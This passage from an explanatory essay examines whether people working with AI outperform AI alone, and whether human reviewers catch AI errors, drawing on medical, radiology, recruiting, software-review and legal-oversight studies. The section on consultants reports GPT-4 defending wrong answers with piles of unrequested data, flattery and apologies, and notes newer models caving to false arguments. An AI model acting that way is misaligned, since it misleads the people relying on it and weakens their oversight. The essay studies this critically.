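| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when deciding | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 |

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When the person did, the two together outperformed either alone. When the AI did, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. The AI's lead over people was therefore roughly 1.3 standard deviations, and working with it closed a little more than half of that gap.

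Combining people with AI also worked better in creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, than in decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options. That difference is statistically significant, but only 34 of the effects came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to AI. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

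A simpler explanation may be that teams looked better at creating content partly because AI was not yet ahead of people at it. In their 2026 follow-up, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but about matched them on creation tasks. If this explanation is right, teams' advantage on creation tasks should shrink as models write better. Noy and Zhang had already found that ChatGPT's raw essays scored as well as edited ones.

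Readers can infer little about any particular job from the averages, because about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Margondai and colleagues warn that most of the experiments predate current language models and used simple systems that sorted cases into categories. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the survey mainly covers that arrangement.

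The follow-up on generative AI showed much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That gap shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that measured AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

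### Corrections and overrides

Suppose a dairy uses AI to decide which of 100 customer complaints call for a laboratory test, and the AI gets 90 right. A reviewer then checks all 100 decisions. She corrects 4 of the 10 errors but overturns 9 of the 90 right decisions, which leaves 85 right (90 + 4 − 9), 5 fewer than the AI got alone.

She is four times as likely to change a wrong decision (40%) as a right one (10%), so she can clearly tell them apart to some extent. But there are nine times as many right decisions for her to spoil. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, a reviewer improves the result only if

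correction rate / override rate > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The table applies the same reviewer's rates to AI of different quality.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Final result | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right | 20 | 5 | 65 right | 1 |
| 80 right | 8 | 8 | 80 right | 4 |
| 90 right | 4 | 9 | 85 right | 9 |
| 98 right | 0.8 | 9.8 | 89 right | 49 |

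Like the consultant in the earlier example, the reviewer contributes less as the AI improves, going from adding 15 right answers to removing 9. If she gets no better at catching errors, she can help an AI that is right 98% of the time only by overturning fewer than 1 in 120 of its right answers. She would probably learn to overrule a very good system less often, but people who defer more also tend to let more errors through.

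Whether people improve on the AI's answers depends on its accuracy and on how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the experiments with fake hotel reviews and bird pictures, the AI was 73% accurate at both tasks, so to break even, people had to be about 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. Their changes raised accuracy by 17 percentage points with bird pictures but lowered it by 4 with hotel reviews, because they were better at telling when the AI was wrong about the birds.

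Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the reviewer's 4 corrections caught contaminated batches that the AI had passed, each of which would have cost the dairy $10,000, and her 9 overrides led to needless tests at $200 each. She saves $40,000 and wastes $1,800, even though she lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

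### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known case of a person with AI doing worse than the AI alone comes from medicine. In late 2023, for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

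For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points, so a score of 92% mostly reflects how complete and well reasoned the answer was, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

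Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is weaker than it looks, though many accounts treat it as proof that doctors make AI's results worse.

The score for GPT-4 alone comes from three runs of the six cases. GPT-4's estimated lead over doctors without AI was 16 percentage points, but the true lead could plausibly be from 2 to 30. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the doctors received no training in using it. A clinician had already examined each patient and decided which facts belonged in the case summary. Goh and colleagues say that their results don't justify letting AI diagnose patients without a doctor.

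The lack of benefit to doctors is uncertain too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. The trial also didn't test why doctors failed to match the model. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed good answers. They spent only about nine minutes on each case, so they may also have left out points that GPT-4 would have included. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a companion trial with 92 doctors, access to GPT-4 did improve answers to open-ended questions about how to manage patients.

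*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial designed to improve how doctors and AI work together. It used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors, but gave them a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors pasted in the whole case, and the AI produced its own diagnosis. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other group answered alone first, and the AI then compared their answers with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised both.

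| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% or 90% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Either way, the doctors using the AI nearly matched it, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The most likely reason they came so close is that every doctor now saw a full answer from the AI, though the trial changed several things at once and can't show which mattered. The trial is good evidence that doctors do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that they do better than the AI alone (synergy).

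The transcripts also suggest that the AI's diagnosis was not always independent, as it was meant to be. When a doctor pasted in an answer along with the case, GPT-4 appeared to favour that answer, despite instructions to analyse the case first. This would make it less likely to correct the doctor's errors.

Both trials used GPT-4, and models have since improved. According to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Brodeur and colleagues found that a later model, designed to reason at length before answering, outperformed doctors on several tests of diagnosis and treatment, including some with real emergency cases. Even if doctors in a trial reached GPT-4's level, they might still perform much worse than a current model.

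### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

People can also fall short because they combine the AI's information with their own incorrectly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, or both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, not a language model. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

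The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved their own estimates closer to the AI's, but on average made them no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information the AI lacked, and synergy was possible. Given a random patient with a condition and another without it, the AI would rate the first as more likely to have it 85% of the time. The best possible combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would do so 88% of the time.

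Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes that prevented this. One was underweighting, which they measured by comparing radiologists with the correct rule for combining two independent pieces of evidence:

new odds = own odds × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in a patient with the condition than in one without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the AI's output is eight times more likely in a patient with pneumonia. The new odds should be 0.25 × 8 = 2, or a 67% chance. The radiologists instead behaved as if they raised their own odds to the power of 0.88 and the strength of the AI's evidence to the power of 0.26, which gives odds of about 0.5, or a 34% chance.

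The radiologists' other mistake was counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so if the AI's estimate reflects a faint shadow the radiologist has already noticed, it adds little. The radiologists treated it as new evidence. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

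Double counting made the AI harmful in some cases, whereas underweighting alone would only have made it less helpful. The AI's estimates improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced their accuracy when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate.

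People may underweight AI advice less as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Their growing agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, since some of the earlier rejections may have been right. Patient mortality didn't change.

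### Experiments that found synergy

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others in conversation with a language model. Alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. People working with either model scored higher than they or that model did alone.

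Copying can't explain all of this, because people also improved on questions the model couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that with GPT-4o, people went from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment, 1,621 people received an AI's advice and reasons but couldn't reply. The advice helped them when the AI was right, but they did worse than people without AI on every question it got wrong. Conversation may explain the difference between the two experiments, since it allows someone to question a doubtful step or supply a missing fact. But the experiments also used different tasks and different AI, so comparing them doesn't prove that conversation was the reason.

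In the same data, the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to their ability to work alone, even using the highest estimate of the correlation between the two. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak problem solvers by about 59%, which makes solo skill matter less. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI did and didn't know got better answers from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. In these tasks, AI seems to have partly replaced the ability to find the answer and complemented the ability to direct and question a partner.

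*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that a person and a language model together made better decisions about how much stock to order than either did without the other. In every case, a standard optimisation algorithm first proposed an order. Then either a person made the decision, the model made it, or the model revised the proposal before a person decided. The combination of model and person scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484. The result covers only three patterns of demand, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

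People and AI can also achieve synergy without working together. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combining the separate diagnoses of people and AI models gave more accurate results than either people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. For example, if two doctors and one model suggest the right disease and two other models each suggest a different wrong one, the right disease wins the vote without anyone having to work out which model to trust. The method requires several opinions on every case, which few workplaces would pay for in routine work.

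### Knowing which partner is right

When a person and an AI disagree, someone has to choose between their answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a perfect choice would improve accuracy. The researchers collected 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI, such as whether a model is lying or a plan is unsafe. Three people answered each question. On its own, their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

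Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. People alone therefore scored 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. People also added more than a second AI did. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect choice between a person's answer and a model's would reach 78 to 79%, while a perfect choice between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's would reach 75%.

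Shi and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tested rules for when to use the human answer across 260 combinations of tasks, models and measures of confidence. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using only the human or only the AI, whichever was better overall.

Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. When raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with reasons, their corrections fell from 12.7 to about 7 per 100 questions and their overrides from 15.5 to about 11, and they scored 61.7%. The comparison with Sonnet alone is somewhat unfair to the raters because, on two sets of questions, that version of Sonnet could search the web and their assistant couldn't. Another method, in which Gemini split a question into parts and people were asked about the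 parts where it had low confidence, scored 64.5%. That is about one point above Gemini alone, which could be due to chance.

The researchers had chosen questions that models find hard, so people had more to correct than they would in most work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found less room for improvement. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to just 69.3%. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed correcting.

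When the person and the AI do different parts of the work, the person doesn't have to choose between two complete answers. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 survey divided the work in a way set in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone could be due to chance. In the 2026 follow-up, experiments that divided the work showed more synergy than those that didn't, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to divide. A more direct test would randomly assign people either to review the AI's complete answer or to do only the part they are better at.

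## Whether workers catch the AI's mistakes

A reviewer can stop an AI's errors only if she has time to check its output and notices what is wrong. Oversight capacity combines how much AI output people can check with the share of its errors they catch.

Suppose the dairy manager reviews 10 AI-drafted documents a week. One in ten contains an error, and she catches 80% of the errors. On average,

errors missed = documents × error rate × share not caught = 10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2

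or about one every five weeks. A year later the dairy has a better model that makes half as many errors per document, but it now produces 40 documents a week. She still has five hours for reviewing, so each document gets 7.5 minutes instead of 30, and she catches only half of the errors.

| | Documents a week | Share with an error | Errors caught | Errors missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 10% | 80% | 0.2 |
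| Better model | 40 | 5% | 50% | 1.0 |

Five times as many errors now reach the public, although the model is twice as accurate. To get back to 0.2 public errors a week, she would have to catch 90% of the errors with a quarter of the time for each document.

The dairy might still prefer the second arrangement, which produces about 29 more sound documents a week but 0.8 more missed errors. That is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 36 times as much harm as a sound document does good. An error in a social media post probably isn't that harmful, but a wrong batch number in a recall notice easily could be.

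### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, uses conversation logs from the BCG experiment to examine what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's advice. These consultants were working on the Kleding case, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and tried to validate its answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or arguing for another view.

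Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, which matches the number of consultants who had GPT-4 for the case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, gives 72, the number of consultants whose validation attempts the researchers analysed. Those 72 made 132 attempts. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts. These probably came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each, because 72 people would have had to write about 60 each in at most an hour.

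Seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation, if the 72 were the only ones who tried. Some of them may have checked its answers against the interview notes on their own.

When consultants challenged GPT-4, it usually produced more support for its first answer. Walsh describes three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information that favoured its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to GPT-4's credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that users received large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

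The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", which implies an intention that can't be established from the logs. Many of the consultants had asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, and it did. The same reply would have been useful if the answer had been right. The study also had no comparison group in which the model answered challenges neutrally, so it can't show how many consultants were persuaded by these replies.

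Downes (2026) objects that the researchers studied OpenAI's 2023 model, and doubts that their case has a correct answer. The doubt about the case is fairly weak, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand. The objection about the model is more serious, because developers have retrained their models many times since, and newer ones can fail in the opposite way. *Study* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes tests in which generative AI models gave in to users who argued for something false.

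A model that defends wrong answers and a model that abandons right ones create the same problem for a reviewer, because neither one's reaction to a challenge reveals much about whether the answer was right. Suppose that 10% of the batch numbers in the dairy's drafts are wrong. When the manager asks "Are you sure?", the model stands by right numbers 80% of the time and by wrong ones 70% of the time. If it stands by a number, the chance that the number is wrong is

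(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.07 / 0.79, or about 9%

She has learned almost nothing from asking. A look at the production record would settle the matter.

Newer evidence also suggests that people are at a disadvantage in an argument with AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. These experiments tested persuasion on issues and donations, not the defence of a business analysis. But the BCG consultants also received a long stream of supporting data, so asking a model for short answers may help a reviewer keep her own view.

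Properly checking an AI's summary takes much of the work that the summary was supposed to save. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a Claude model rate papers by relevance and then write a 1,500-word review of the ones it rated highest. The review seemed competent at first, but the researchers found that spotting its faults required knowing the field, and fixing them required reading the papers. This is one example, which the researchers judged themselves, but any editor of AI text faces the same difficulty.

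### Less care with better AI

In the dairy example, the manager caught fewer errors because she had less time. People may also check less carefully because the AI is usually right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. He randomly varied whether they received an AI's recommendations and how good those recommendations were.

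Recruiters with the better AI assessed applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on the résumés and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI stayed more alert and learned to work with it. These differences came mostly from the more experienced recruiters, so experience did not protect people from relying too much on a good tool.

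Workers can reasonably check a more accurate AI somewhat less carefully. Suppose that reading a résumé closely takes five minutes and reveals half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong about one résumé in five, a recruiter finds one mistake for every 50 minutes of reading. If it is wrong about one in twenty, she finds one every 200 minutes, and her employer might well want her to spend the time on something else. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study reduced their checking so much that the better AI led to worse results, which is overreliance.

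The tool in that experiment predicted which candidates were suitable rather than writing text, so the result may not apply exactly to writing tools. The result also doesn't justify buying a worse model. If a model is more accurate alone than any model with human review, the employer gains by using it even when reviewers stop paying attention.

Rare errors are also hard to spot even when people are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching a picture differs from reading a report, but both involve looking for something that usually isn't there.

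The best-known evidence from ordinary office work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), which collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers, as Margondai and colleagues describe. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not measure whether they missed errors. Someone who trusts AI with a task may have learned from experience that it does that task well. People who like to think of themselves as careful may also report more confidence in their own skill and more checking. The survey's results point in the same direction as Dell'Acqua's experiment, but they can't establish what causes the effect or how much harm it does.

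Reviewers can also lose an independent standard to check against. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say over candidates, but many used generative AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for scoring interviews, or summarise what a candidate had said. A recruiter who compares an AI summary with AI-written criteria may find that the two agree, even if the criteria omit what the job needs and the summary omits the candidate's best answer. She would notice these omissions only if she had decided for herself what the job required or had listened to the interview.

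Interviews can't show how often this led to bad hiring. The researchers recruited most of their participants by contacting 560 people, and those who agreed may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. But the participants' accounts show that goal-setting had partly moved to the AI before any checking began, so counting the decisions people approve overstates how much they control.

### More output than people can check

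AI saves far more time on drafting than on checking. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool called AutoIND cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to begin testing new drugs in people. The paper makes a strong case for adopting the tool, but the figure covers only first drafts. Experts still had to clarify the emphasis, make sure nothing was missing and correct the terminology.

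Suppose an application once took 30 hours to draft and 10 to check. With a 97% saving in drafting time, drafting would take 0.9 hours and checking would still take 10, so checking would grow from a quarter of the work to 92% of it. In the 40 hours that used to produce one application, the team could now produce 3.7 if it checked each one as thoroughly as before, or many more if it checked less.

The most detailed record of how a company handles that choice comes from software, so it offers a comparison for writing work rather than direct evidence about it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which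 a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. Each active developer produced 2.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The table converts the researchers' percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

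| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, and wrote comments on more. But the number of pull requests grew so much faster that the share with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and the number that nobody looked at rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

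Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. Developers undo a change only when someone notices that it is wrong, so if people look at less of the code, a company could miss more errors and, for a time, record fewer of them. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught, or the AI-written code may have had fewer faults, and the data can't separate these explanations.

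This company was unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit spending on it. Part of the growth in output also came from changes that affected all its developers at once, so the researchers can't say exactly how much AI contributed. Even so, the developers produced more than their colleagues could read.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar imbalance among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases (finished, published versions) by 30%. More new apps appeared in four online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not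 increase.

The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, output depends entirely on whichever is scarcer, and higher values make replacement easier. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to

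output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code from the previous stage, *H* is human effort, both start at 1, and the equal weights are an assumption for this example. If AI doubles *A* and people work no more than before, output rises by 21%. If AI produced unlimited code, output would still rise by only 26%. In this model, AI complements human effort very strongly: the more code there is, the more an extra hour of review or release work adds.

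But the researchers infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not observe people running out of time. Other factors could also explain the pattern. AI may write longer code for the same feature, in which case much of the extra code would never have led to more products. Developers may also release new versions on a fixed schedule. The researchers also model review as useful effort without measuring how many errors it catches.

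Science may face a similar bottleneck as AI agents begin to propose hypotheses and design experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question this raises for science funders and policymakers.

Human review is less of a bottleneck where a computer can do the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how formal languages such as Lean, in which a program verifies every step of a proof, have made results in theoretical computer science much easier to validate. Much software also comes with automatic tests. Most professional writing has no equivalent. A program could compare the batch number in a recall notice with the production record, but it could not prove that a parent who reads the notice will throw away the right yoghurt. Human reviewers may therefore face more pressure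 with text than with code, although errors in many texts also do less damage.

Academic reviewers already face this pressure. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful work. Neither is reliable any longer, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the writing. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the BCG result that wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 read better than right ones written without it.

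### What the law requires of human overseers

Several laws rely on people to catch AI's errors. The most detailed is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

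Article 26 requires the organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company would have trouble meeting that standard if it gave an inexperienced employee a thousand AI-ranked applications to approve in one morning.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

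The Act would not normally treat a press release or a consultant's slides as high-risk. Article 50 is more relevant to writers. It requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An organisation that wants to avoid this disclosure therefore has a reason to add a reviewer, but the Article does not specify how many errors the reviewer must catch.

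Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, since experiments show that they often follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer every concern about the algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and that this person takes the blame when something goes wrong, even though the agency and its supplier largely determined the decision.

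Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that people serve purposes besides correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including taking responsibility, treating the people affected with dignity, and slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. An applicant who can explain her case to a person may benefit even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm. This is a good reason to keep people involved in some decisions, but it doesn't answer Green's concern about safety, because a rule that exists to catch errors fails if it doesn't catch them, whatever else it achieves. Crootof and colleagues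 want lawmakers to be clear about which purpose a person is there to serve.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it names automation bias and makes developers responsible for designing systems people can oversee, so the burden doesn't fall entirely on the reviewer. But knowing about a bias may not help much. The BCG consultants who were warned about GPT-4's mistakes did no better on the Kleding case than those who weren't, and possibly worse.

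Green also wrote before ChatGPT, and mostly about tools that give a score or prediction. People do catch some errors in AI-written text, and they correct more in some tasks than in others. Green's conclusion about evidence still holds, and this variation arguably strengthens it, because a lawmaker can't assume that people in any particular job will catch errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must find in a test.

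### Planted errors, first drafts and automated checkers

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some itself. Suppose the dairy inserts 20 false details into a month's drafts and the manager finds 12, or 60%. If she also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 (30 / 0.60), and she missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. Her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so she may have missed between 7 and 53 real errors. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, and someone has to remove all the planted errors before publication.

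Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Airport security staff use the same idea when they add images of imaginary weapons to scans of real bags. In a 2007 follow-up to their experiment on rare objects, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. That evidence comes from people searching images, so it may not apply to an editor who reads AI drafts all day, but an employer could test this cheaply.

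Forming their own view first may protect people from being swayed by an AI, but the evidence is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods with 199 people on a nutrition task. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when they immediately saw it with an explanation. They liked these methods less, however. Everett and colleagues' trial found no such advantage for doctors who answered first, perhaps because the AI tended to favour the answer they had already given.

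For writing tasks, producing an independent first draft gives up most of the time that AI saves. A quicker alternative is to write down the essential facts and aims before opening the AI's draft. The dairy manager could take two minutes to note the batch number, the refund procedure and the one thing that customers must do. She would then have a standard for judging the draft that didn't come from the AI. This method wasn't tested in the experiments described here, so its benefit is a guess based on the methods that were.

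Automated checkers are the only remedy that can keep pace with AI output. Walsh reports that the persuasion study's researchers recommend using separate "judge agents" to criticise a model's work, along with checking facts outside the chat. In *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith also recommend a second model to technology managers, because in a separate session it would not be defending its own earlier answer. Neither source tested whether judge agents would have stopped the BCG consultants from choosing the wrong brand.

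In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised to be correct. But three AI reviewers together made only about half of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore tends to add less than the first, and less than a person would.

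A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had similar results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper. These are opinions, and people may not notice the points that human reviewers miss.

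A checker helps less when it misses the same errors that the person misses. With the dairy's better model, 2 of the 40 documents each week contain errors, and the manager catches half.

| Arrangement | Errors missed a week |
|---|---|
| Manager alone catches half | 1.0 |
| Checker catches half of the errors she misses | 0.5 |
| Checker catches only errors she would have caught anyway | 1.0 |
| Checker catches half, and she relaxes and catches only a quarter of the rest | 0.75 |

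Dell'Acqua's experiment makes the last row plausible, because the checker is another AI that is usually right. Even in that case, the dairy does better with the checker than with the manager alone. It would do worse only if the checker and the manager together caught fewer than half of the errors, for example if the checker found 40% and the manager caught 10% of the rest.

Organisations can also choose which work to check most carefully. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Suppose that 5 of the dairy's 40 documents could seriously harm someone if they were wrong. The manager could spend 30 minutes on each of those five and catch 80% of their errors, as she did with the older model. She would then have about four minutes for each of the other 35, and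 might catch 40% of their errors. In total she would miss slightly more errors, 1.1 a week instead of 1.0, but she would miss one in the dangerous documents only every twenty weeks instead of every eight.

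## Whether relying on AI weakens the skill of checking it

People can check an AI's work only if they know enough to recognise a mistake, and relying on AI may change how much they know. People who use AI for an unfamiliar task often learn less than people who do it themselves, especially when they let the AI supply the answer. There is much less evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. In the most relevant experiment on professional writing, experienced patent lawyers who had used an AI tool for three months did better than their colleagues at correcting a flawed draft without the tool.

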